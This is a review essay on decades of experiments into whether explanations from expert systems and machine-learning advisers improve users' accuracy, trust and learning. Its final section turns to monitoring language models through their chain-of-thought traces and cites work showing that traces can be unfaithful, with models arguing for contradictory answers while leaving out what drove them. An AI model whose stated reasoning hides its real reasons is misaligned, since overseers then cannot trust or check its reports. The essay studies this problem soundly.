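Studies of whole systems reveal little about what the explanations contribute. Nah and Benbasat cite a 1999 experiment in which groups of novices performed better with a knowledge-based system than without one, and a 2000 experiment in which such a system did not help novice groups. In either experiment, the system's advice could have mattered more than its explanations.

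Nah (1997), in *An experimental study of the effects of the use of an expert support system*, separated the effects of a system's analyses from those of its explanations by comparing three levels of support: no system, the analyses alone, and the analyses with explanations. Both the analyses and the explanations helped transfer the system's knowledge to novices, and the explanations also increased trust. According to Nah and Benbasat, their 2000 paper found that the explanations were mainly responsible for the shift in groups' judgements.

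Such comparisons are better evidence of whether explanations improve decisions than the correlations Dhaliwal and Gregor found between explanation use and better decisions, because Dhaliwal and Gregor's participants chose how much to use the explanations.

An experiment that randomly assigns access to explanations measures the effect of offering them, which may be much smaller than the effect of reading them. Suppose 20% of users open the explanations, and reading them makes those users 15 percentage points more accurate. Overall accuracy then rises by only 3 points, and a small experiment would probably not detect the increase.

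A researcher could divide the 3 points by 20% to recover the 15, but only if explanations have no effect on people who don't open them. This is doubtful, because having an explanation facility may make a system look trustworthy even to people who don't use it. Accountants followed INSOLVE's recommendations more often when its facility was available, although they may not have used it much. This estimate would also apply only to people who open explanations when they can.

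An employer deciding whether to pay for an explanation facility needs the smaller figure, since it includes everyone who will ignore the explanations, while the larger one is more relevant to a teacher who can require students to read them. Suermondt and Cooper wondered whether clinicians in hospitals would want explanations at all or would accept the computer's conclusions without question, especially since producing explanations required considerably more computation.

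### More acceptance or better selection

A simple calculation shows why a test needs some wrong advice. Suppose a user working alone is right 70% of the time, and gives their own answer whenever they reject the system's. This differs from the earlier yes-or-no example, in which rejecting the advice meant choosing the only alternative. Let *r* be the probability that the system is right, *a* the probability that the user accepts right advice, and *b* the probability that the user accepts wrong advice. If the user's own answers are equally accurate whether or not the system is right, overall accuracy is

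*r*[*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)] + 0.7(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose that, without explanations, a user accepts half of a system's correct advice and half of its incorrect advice. One style of explanation raises acceptance to 90% for both. Another raises it to 90% for correct advice but leaves it at 50% for incorrect advice.

| How often the system is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy when acceptance rises for all advice | Accuracy when acceptance rises only for right advice |
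|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 75% | 79% | 85% |
| 60% | 65% | 61% | 72% |

When the system is always right, as in the anaesthesia study, both styles of explanation raise accuracy from 85% to 97%, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart. When it is right 80% of the time, both still raise accuracy, but the selective style raises it much more. When it is right 60% of the time, the style that increases acceptance of all advice lowers accuracy. In general, accepting more advice indiscriminately improves accuracy only if the system is right more often than the user.

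Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989), made a similar calculation but also counted the time that users spend considering advice. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone 60%. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, without being able to tell right from wrong. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left for the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The accuracy of the pair is

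0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

so the user would do better either to accept all the advice or to ignore it.

If the user instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%. Lehner and colleagues present this as a worthwhile improvement, and it is more accurate than the user working alone, but accepting all the advice would still give 70%. By the same formula, a user who rejects right advice at the same rate as they accept wrong advice would have to keep that rate at or below 22% to do as well as accepting everything.

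This is a demanding standard for explanations, which also take time to read. Lehner and colleagues consider the objection that a rule trace might help users solve the problem themselves even if they reject the advice. They reply that a program could display such an analysis without recommending anything, so this benefit would not justify giving advice.

They also argue that, without strong evidence to the contrary, researchers should assume that users cannot tell right advice from wrong. If users could, the weaker problem solver would be outperforming the stronger one before even working on the problem. This seems too pessimistic, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, if an explanation shows which accounts the system used, a loan officer who would need an hour to calculate a set of ratios might see within seconds that the accounts were from the wrong year.

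Checking is less useful when the user and the system tend to fail on the same problems. Lehner and colleagues imagine a user who is right 60% of the time, but only on problems that the system also gets right. When this user correctly rejects the system's advice, their own answer is also wrong. If they accept 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, their accuracy is 67%, compared with 74% if their successes were independent of the system's. Lehner and colleagues describe the effect of such overlap as usually small, but in this example it lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

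Expert systems are particularly likely to have this problem because their builders take the knowledge from people in the same field as the users. Lehner and colleagues suggest that designing decision aids to imitate human experts may be a mistake. A system that reasoned differently might make up for more of its users' weaknesses, but its explanations would probably be harder for them to follow.

### Experiments with wrong advice

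Some researchers did give users wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 study in which physicians interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Correct advice from a computer made them more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without help.

Wrong advice will almost inevitably make users less accurate than they would be alone. In the worked example, a user who is right 70% of the time alone and accepts half of the wrong advice will be right in only 35% of the cases where the system is wrong. If explanations raise acceptance of all advice to 90%, the user will be right in only 7% of those cases. An experiment on explanations should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the system is wrong, and compare users who had explanations with users who had the same wrong advice without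 them.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied how people who followed an expert system's mistakes differed from people who did not. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less when questioned later, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system, which the Elaboration Likelihood Model calls taking the peripheral route.

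Disagreement could also have caused the effort, rather than resulted from it. People who disagree with advice have to work out what is wrong with it and find another answer, which takes more effort than agreeing and makes the case easier to remember. Dijkstra's comparison therefore does not prove that making people study the advice would have led them to reject it. But it suggests that even an explanation that exposed the error might have made little difference to about half of the participants, because they would hardly have read it.

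The form of the advice may discourage people from studying it. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules, much like a MYCIN trace. People who find a problem easy may see less reason to check the answer. If so, a trace could make errors harder to catch even though it contains the steps a user would need to examine. This is a conjecture, because it combines results from two separate experiments.

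Explaining why a system might err, rather than explaining its conclusions, can also lead people to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

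This added reliance is useful when an aid is more accurate than the person using it. A student who sees a good aid make an obvious mistake may abandon it and do worse alone, and explaining the mistake could prevent that. But the same explanation also increased reliance on aids that were not accurate enough to justify it. It seems to have made errors more acceptable without making students good enough at judging which aids to rely on.

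This result seems to conflict with the recommendation by Lehner and colleagues to give users an accurate understanding of how a decision aid works. They cite a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system dramatically improved performance. The two findings are compatible if explaining an aid's weaknesses helps only when users can tell whether a weakness matters in the case before them. For example, students told that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people would know when to doubt it if they could see a suspicious shadow on a slide. Otherwise, they would learn only that its mistakes have an understandable cause.

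The same applies to the rebuttal in Toulmin's model. A loan officer who reads that a low liquidity ratio is misleading for supermarkets can easily check whether the applicant is one. A warning about firms with "unusual trading patterns" would be true but much less useful, and might make the system seem candid without helping the officer find an error.

Lehner and colleagues also proposed that a system could warn users about particular cases, such as when important data are missing or when a small change in the assumptions would change the recommendation. Such warnings could make users less likely to accept doubtful advice without changing how often they accept other advice. In the worked example, this kind of selectivity improved accuracy most. But a system can warn only about weaknesses its builders anticipated. MYCIN could have had complete data on a child with a dangerous infection and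 still applied its rule against tetracycline without warning.

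## Whether users learned from explanations

Users need their own knowledge to catch errors that an expert system's builders did not foresee, and working with the system can add to that knowledge or erode it. A user may therefore make good decisions with the system but worse ones without it. People open explanations partly because they want to learn, but to find out whether they have learned anything, researchers have to test them again without the system.

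In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) describe a 2008 experiment in which one group of management accountants trained with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another searched printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the training, but several weeks later, when neither group had any materials, it remembered less and performed worse.

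### Losing a skill or never acquiring it

Arnold and colleagues define deskilling as either professionals losing knowledge they no longer use or newcomers failing to develop that knowledge because the technology does the work that would have taught them. An older definition, which Martha Eining used in a 1987 thesis, applies to jobs instead of people. A job is deskilled in this sense when someone with little knowledge can do it by looking things up on a computer, even if no one has forgotten anything.

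Sutton and colleagues report that a corporate finance department introduced a system that took over some of its tax planning and compliance work. When the organisation dropped the system a few years later, the same staff could no longer do the work competently.

More evidence about newcomers comes from a 2008 study that Arnold and colleagues cite. Auditors with about six years' experience tried to identify a client's business risks without their firms' software. Those from firms whose software tightly controlled the audit did much worse than those from firms with looser systems. The software may not be the whole reason, since the firms may also recruit and train people differently.

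An auditor who has never learned to identify these risks has little knowledge to compare with a system's explanation. Explanations seemed a natural remedy because they show an expert's knowledge to users while they work.

### Students tested without the system

David Murphy tested this remedy on 67 senior-level accounting students. He randomly assigned them to do learning exercises with an expert system that gave explanations, the same kind of system without explanations, or a manual aid. Both expert-system groups did worse than the manual-aid group on a later test of semantic memory, meaning general conceptual knowledge. The manual-aid group also outperformed the group with explanations on a decision case that drew on both concepts and memory of particular experiences. The groups did not differ significantly in applying what they had learned to an analogous problem.

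Murphy and Phillips (1991) report a similar result in *The effects of expert system use on entry-level accounting expertise*. Among 65 students, those who worked from a summary of an accounting standard developed more expertise than either expert-system group, and explanations made no significant difference. The two experiments are so alike in design and size that they may not be independent evidence.

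Expert systems did better than the alternatives in Eining (1987), *The Impact of an Expert System as a Decision Aid on Learning*. In this experiment, 191 accounting students rated a company's controls over its payroll from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that every possible safeguard against error and fraud was present. They rated five cases without help in the first week, practised on 24 others over the next three weeks, and then rated the original five again without help. After each practice case, every student saw an experienced audit manager's rating of it. Eining measured error as the distance from the manager's ratings.

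| Aid during practice | Average error in the last session | Change since the first session | Minutes per case in the last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Paper questionnaire | 23.8 | +0.9 | 2.3 |
| Expert system without explanations | 19.7 | −4.6 | 2.1 |
| Expert system with explanations | 19.7 | −3.2 | 2.2 |

Only the expert-system groups improved, and explanations did not increase that improvement. Students could press a key to see the rules behind a rating, but the computer did not record whether they did, so they may have read the rules without learning from them or never looked at them.

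The expert-system groups may also have learned little about payroll controls. The expert had rated the five test cases 70, 40, 65, 30 and 25, so a student who answered 50 every time would have had an average error of 18, smaller than that of any group. Students who had learned to rank the cases as the expert did would also have agreed with one another, but the average correlation between two students' ratings was only about 0.1 in the expert-system groups, compared with nearly 0.4 in the others. The expert-system students' ratings had fallen on average, so they may have learned to be stricter without learning to tell strong controls from weak ones.

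Eining's and Murphy's results may conflict partly because Eining tested students on the kind of judgement they had practised, while Murphy mainly tested concepts. *Expert Systems versus Traditional Methods for Teaching Accounting Issues* (1992) reports an experiment that measured both kinds of knowledge. Students learned transfer pricing, which is how a company prices goods that one of its divisions sells to another. Those who used an expert system did better on procedures but did not seem to understand why the procedures worked. Those who received ordinary instruction learned more facts. The difference in tests does not fully explain the conflict, though, because Murphy's manual-aid group also did better on a decision case.

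### How much to explain, when, and about what

Odom and Dorr had students evaluate payroll controls with one of six versions of an expert system. The explanations had one of three levels of elaboration (how much they expanded on the basic feedback) and appeared either continuously during the session or at the end, as was traditional in such systems.

More elaboration generally led students to learn fewer facts, especially when the explanations came at the end. With continuous explanations, some elaboration helped, but beyond a certain point it stopped helping, possibly because the students had too much to take in. Neither the amount of elaboration nor the placement of the explanations affected how well students learned procedures.

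Students who received the explanation at the end may have learned less because they had already finished the evaluation and had no next step to apply it to. They also received all the text at once, which may have been too much to read in one sitting. The experiment cannot separate these two possible causes.

The kind of knowledge in an explanation also affects learning. Smedley and Sutton (2004) gave 294 accounting students one of eight versions of a knowledge-based system, with different combinations of explanations about facts and about procedures. Explanations of facts helped students somewhat to learn facts and more clearly to learn procedures. Explanations of procedures did not improve their procedural knowledge.

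This result fits Anderson's theory that people build procedures from facts. Students who knew the relevant facts could work out a procedure as they used the system, while those who read a description of the procedure may have followed it without learning it. The definitions that INSOLVE's less experienced users favoured may therefore have been the explanations most likely to teach them something.

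### Three days with INSOLVE

Students have little skill to lose, and a short experiment gives them little time to learn, so Arnold and colleagues used the three-day INSOLVE training to ask whether a better design could counteract deskilling in practising accountants. The table shows how closely the accountants' arrangements of concepts matched the experts' after training with each combination of explanations and screen layout. A score above 0.3 counts as strong agreement.

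| | Alphabetical layout | Experts' layout |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary explanations | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.248 | 0.274 |

The experts' layout had the larger effect, and adding automatic explanations to it made almost no difference. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the two together may have been too much to absorb.

However, this test favored the layout. Accountants in those groups had spent much of the training looking at the experts' arrangement, and the test asked them to arrange the same concepts. Some may have remembered the screen. This objection applies less to the benefit of automatic explanations, but the p-value of 0.10 for that benefit matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.20.

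A better measure of deskilling would have been how well the accountants handled cases alone. On the last afternoon they worked without INSOLVE, repeating two cases from the first day, and many said afterwards that the cases had become very simple. But the published analysis covers only the arrangements of concepts, and people can misjudge their own progress.

### Feeling informed and doing better

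In an experiment reported in *Tell me more, tell me more* (2024), Förster, Broder and colleagues measured both participants' impressions and their performance. They asked 573 people online to match ten street photographs to Berlin, Hamburg, Jerusalem or Tel Aviv. After each answer, participants saw the answer of an image-recognition program, which was right 88% of the time in testing. About half also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the program's answer, such as the red brick buildings typical of Hamburg.

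Unlike most users of expert systems, these participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. They could then see from the highlighting what they had overlooked, and apply that to the next photograph.

Förster and colleagues expected explanations to make people feel they had learned more, both by making the feedback more informative and by improving performance. They found support for the first route among the 233 participants who had never visited Germany or Israel. With explanations, these participants rated the feedback as more informative, and people who rated it as more informative also said they had learned more. The 340 who had visited at least one of the countries did not find the feedback more informative with explanations.

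The second route failed, because participants who matched more photographs correctly did not report learning more (the correlation was 0.06). Förster and colleagues use "learning outcome" to mean this self-report, so the clearest benefit in the experiment is that some participants felt they had learned.

The evidence that participants improved is weak. Explanations had no significant direct effect on the number of correct matches across all participants. The reported correlation suggests that people with explanations correctly matched about 0.25 more photographs out of ten. Förster and colleagues found positive effects when they analysed the two groups separately, with an indirect effect through informativeness for those who had not visited and a direct effect for those who had, but both were significant only at the 10% level. Participants also took no final test after the feedback stopped.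 Nobody told them when the program was wrong, so some may have learned its mistakes.

### Whether users had to do anything with the explanation

These results may mean that people learn from an explanation when they have to use it. In Odom and Dorr's study, the students who got continuous explanations received them while they still had steps to complete, and Förster's participants could apply each explanation to the next photograph. Murphy's manual-aid group presumably had to work out for themselves much of what the expert system did for the others.

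Sutton and colleagues draw on research about internet searches suggesting that people who can easily look something up tend to remember where to find it instead of the information itself. If this applies to expert systems, making explanations easy to reach, as Gregor and Benbasat advise, will lead users to open more of them but give users less reason to remember what they read.

Other results count against this reading. In Eining's experiment, students using the questionnaire had to go through each case and record who performed which task, but they improved no more than students with no aid. In the INSOLVE training, every accountant had to make a recommendation, consult the system, revise the recommendation and write down the reasons for it, but those with voluntary explanations and the alphabetical layout did not improve. Being active was evidently not enough, perhaps because neither task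 required people to use the explanations.

None of these experiments varied that requirement by itself. A direct test would give all users the same explanations but require only half the users to use each one, for instance by predicting what the system would conclude if one fact in the case changed. All users would then work on new cases without the system. Some should be exceptions to the system's rules, since a user who has learned only to imitate it would get them wrong.

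## Later experiments with explanations from machine-learning systems

By the late 2010s, the adviser in most experiments on explanations was a machine-learning model, a program that learns to make predictions from many examples. Such a model usually has no expert's rule to print. To explain a prediction, researchers often run a second program that estimates how much each part of the input contributed. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The user sees the most influential words highlighted, or a list of facts with weights. Unlike a MYCIN trace, which recorded what the program had done, these explanations only approximate how the model reached its prediction.

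Researchers also changed the experiments, including wrong advice on purpose and measuring overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that participants accepted. They asked whether a person and a model together were more accurate than either alone, a result they called complementary performance. Lehner and colleagues had applied much the same standard to decision aids in their 1989 calculations.

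### Models no more accurate than their users

Several studies had reported that people became more accurate when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so their improvement is not evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

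Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people online, and after a screening test about 100 completed each version of each task. In two of the tasks, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews, participants decided whether each review was positive or negative. The third task used logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions.

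Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were mostly words that LIME had picked out. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers prepared a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People working with the model were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone in any of the tasks, even when a researcher had chosen the highlights by hand.

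That average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily see most of the model's mistakes there. These results for wrong advice come from only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions. The comparison was also demanding, because a confidence figure already gives users a reason to doubt some recommendations. The experiment shows that explanations added little to that figure, but it does not show what they would add to a recommendation given without one.

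One version of the display tested the idea of a rebuttal by also showing the evidence for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who doubt a recommendation still have to solve the problem themselves. The display also gave no warning when the model was confident and wrong.

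Afterwards, participants described how they had used the model, and the researchers classified a sample of their comments. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the model's reasoning. Another 9% said they had used the highlights to get through the review faster.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people do not check explanations on their own, a designer might push them to. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses are meant to interrupt a physician's first impression. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated model, which was right on three-quarters of the meals, suggested replacements and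 estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste.

In the simple designs, the model's advice and its explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or first make their own choice, which they could then revise. Other participants worked without the model. The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient to replace.

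| | No model | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the model, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given no advice. The overall score also rose by only one point. A quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the improvement from 8% to 27% on those meals should have raised the overall score by almost five points. Participants in the forcing designs must therefore have done slightly worse when the model was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%, because they had become more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong.

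Participants could have spotted the model's mistakes by comparing its explanation with the photograph. The explanation listed the ingredients that the model had recognised, and whenever the model was wrong, the list omitted the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice. Most participants did not notice the omission or did not see why it mattered. But every design with a model included explanations, so the experiment tested ways of presenting them and cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

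When the advice was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Dhaliwal had found a similar difference between what users rated as useful and what was associated with better judgements. A company that chose its interface based on users' preferences could easily pick the one that left them most vulnerable to wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues used a short questionnaire to measure how much people enjoyed mental effort. In the simple designs, those who enjoyed it followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others were no better at finding the right ingredient, because they made more mistakes of their own. Dijkstra's work on incorrect expert-system advice suggests instead that people who dislike thinking hard are more likely to rely on advice too much. Reluctance to think may lead some people to follow advice blindly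 and others to ignore it.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Gregor and Benbasat expected people to read an explanation if the benefit outweighed the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) adds the effort of doing the task to this comparison. A user can accept the recommendation without checking it, check it with the help of the explanation, or do the task alone. If the task is easy, the explanation saves no work. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier.

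The experiments tested this with mazes, in which participants had to say which of four exits was the true one. A simulated model was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the exit the model suggested, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the second and third studies reused participants from earlier ones.

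| What the researchers varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a path | 340 | The path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Path drawn on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | Overreliance was lower with the drawn path, and the written one was no better than none |
| How obvious the path's error was | 286 | Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
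| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for drawn paths than written ones |

These are the clearest experiments in which explanations helped people reject wrong advice. The written directions contained the same information as the drawn path but did not help, which is good evidence that the effort of checking matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used the theory to predict a benefit in medium-sized mazes, but the estimated effect there, although in the predicted direction, was too uncertain to support the prediction.

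The explanations were also unusually good, because a wrong exit always came with a visibly impossible path, whereas a real model's wrong answer can come with a sensible explanation. The blue path has a further problem, because a program that could detect where its path crossed a wall could also correct its answer. Only 15 people saw that version. It suggests that people reject advice when they can see it is wrong, which is reassuring, but designers cannot rely on it.

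Vasconcelos and colleagues use their theory to account for the earlier disappointing results. They suggest that in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the reviews were too easy for explanations to save any effort, and the arguments about logic questions were too hard to follow. This may be right, but one could explain almost any failure afterwards by calling the task too easy or the explanation too hard. Measuring the effort each requires before running the experiment would be more convincing. People at work also face different constraints. The paper mentions a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

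### A maze path and a medical prognosis

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this.

| Did the explanation let users verify the answer? | Results | Person and model together beat both alone |
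|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, all of which also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

Fok and Weld's claim is best treated as a hypothesis that explains the results so far, because they sorted studies whose outcomes were already known, and "verifiable" leaves room for judgement. One of the five successes is an experiment with a quiz game. Bansal and colleagues, in an earlier paper that Fok and Weld co-wrote, listed that experiment among those that did not show complementary performance.

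The maze path is its best case. Finding a route through a large maze is slow, but following a drawn one to see whether it crosses a wall is quick. Suppose the model is right with probability *r* and the person, working alone, with probability *h*. A person who can check perfectly will accept every right answer and solve the other problems alone. If those problems are no harder for the person than the rest, accuracy is

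*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*

which is higher than both *r* and *h*. With the maze figures of 0.8 and 0.835, it comes to about 97%. Even a poor adviser would be useful. In Fok and Weld's own example, a model that is right only 10% of the time lifts a person from 80% to 82%.

Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. If the question is which exit is *nearest*, a path to one exit proves very little. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all the exits would solve the problem. But if an exit can be reached by more than one route, the user would still have to trust that the path shown was the shortest.

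A medical prognosis is much harder to check. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of dying within a year, and lists the patient's age, kidney function and recent hospital stay as the main reasons. The physician can usefully confirm that the kidney result is recent and belongs to this patient, but cannot tell from the list whether the figure should be 30% or 10%, because the same reasons would look equally sensible beside either number. Waiting a year would not show whether the figure was right, since a patient with a 30% risk may live or die.

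Because of cases like this, Fok and Weld reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They imagine two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. A loan officer would have no basis for accepting the model's advice about one and rejecting it about the other. They would instead ask whether the user relies on the person or the model according to which is more likely to be right, given what is known at the time. This standard is more sensible for a prognosis, but a physician can apply it only with records of how the model has done on similar patients, which is much the same as what the clinicians who asked for validation wanted.

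Explanations may still reveal that a model is faulty, even when they cannot verify an individual prognosis. Bansal and colleagues mention a model that had learned from its data that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts became suspicious when they saw how the model treated each factor in general. This is consistent with Fok and Weld, who limit their claim to individual decisions and expect explanations to be more useful for auditing and debugging.

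It does limit another of their arguments, that faithfulness (whether an explanation reports what produced the answer) matters less than verifiability. This is plainly true for a maze, because a valid path leads out however the model found it. But only a faithful account of the pneumonia model could have revealed what it had learned about asthma. When users cannot check the answer, they have to judge the method, and an inaccurate description of it helps them very little.

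### Pooled results and recent experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, as one would expect if people often overrule a better adviser or follow a worse one.

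The newest analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots based on language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), which means that a typical person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

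Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI help in studies where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This is the most favourable pooled evidence for explanations, but it only weakly supports the idea that they help people catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison between studies exploratory, because those with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. People also gained more when the AI was stronger than they were, so explanations could have helped simply by making people accept more advice. Vaccaro and colleagues report better results on both comparisons when the person and AI divided the work, but they report a benefit from explanations only in the comparison with people alone.

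Individual experiments still give conflicting results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a randomised experiment that compared advice alone with advice accompanied by influential features, examples, or both. None of the explanations detectably improved any form of reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which concerns judgements of tutors' feedback, cites a more encouraging experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. In the same work, a wrong picture and a wrong text were especially misleading when they agreed, but people were more likely to question the answer when the two conflicted. Two explanations might therefore help users notice an error if a system produced them separately, but do harm if it produced one to match the other.

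### What survived from the expert-system experiments

Suermondt and Cooper had not settled whether explaining wrong advice does harm or good. Bansal and colleagues found cases of both, though the harmful effect appeared in two of their three tasks. In their book-review task, the model added little because it and its users tended to do well on the same reviews, which illustrates a point that Lehner and colleagues had made about decision aids.

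The effort account has held up best. Everett found that having to press a single key could deter people from consulting an explanation, and the maze studies show that the effort of checking it still matters once it is on the screen. Gregor and Benbasat's advice to display explanations automatically therefore looks incomplete, because it does not make them easier to check. In the meal experiment, the designs that showed everything immediately led to the most overreliance. These designs also showed the advice immediately, however, so the result does not prove that explanations should be delayed on their own.

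The later work casts most doubt on the hope that explanations would make decisions more accurate in general. Explanations did improve accuracy in the expert-system experiments, but the systems' advice was either sound or the standard against which accuracy was measured. When Bansal and colleagues used a model with no advantage over the participants and showed its confidence, the gain from explanations disappeared. Differences between experts and novices remain largely untested because the main later experiments recruited members of the public online. This may matter, since such crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 meta-analysis.

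Most of these findings were rediscoveries. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Buçinca and colleagues cite any of the expert-system experiments on explanations, and Fok and Weld do not mention Gregor and Benbasat, Dhaliwal or Mao. Bansal and colleagues do cite a 1991 review of the psychology behind the explanation effect, which Swinney tested on auditors in 1995. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to the older research, adapting their central principle, that people favour whichever strategy an aid makes easier, from a 1994 paper on decision aids by Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat. But they do not cite the 1999 theory of explanations in which Gregor and Benbasat had already applied the same reasoning to the same question.

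## What the findings imply for overseeing language models through their reasoning traces

Many language models now write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before giving an answer. It reads like a person restating the question, trying a method, doubting the result and trying again. Writing the trace makes the models' answers more accurate, and it has also raised the hope that people could oversee a model by reading what it writes. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) quotes the developer OpenAI, which considers the chain of thought "a unique opportunity for monitoring models" if it is "faithful and legible". MYCIN's trace was faithful, but physicians could not always use it.

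### How a reasoning trace differs from MYCIN's

MYCIN's trace came straight from its record of the rules it had tried. A language model generates both its trace and its answer word by word, and it generates the answer from text that includes the trace. The trace can therefore affect the answer without describing everything else that affected it.

The two kinds of trace therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. MYCIN's trace left out the reason for its rule on tetracycline. A language model that advised against the drug for a child would probably mention the risk to the child's teeth, because its trace can include general knowledge, but the trace may leave out what actually produced the advice.

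*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such gaps in models' answers to ordinary questions. One sign of a gap is that a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of questions and argues for both. For example, it may say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Each argument may look reasonable on its own, but something that neither mentions, such as a leaning towards "yes", must have affected the answers. Models trained to write long traces were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

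Even a trace that seems faithful may not help an overseer much. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, and describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors.

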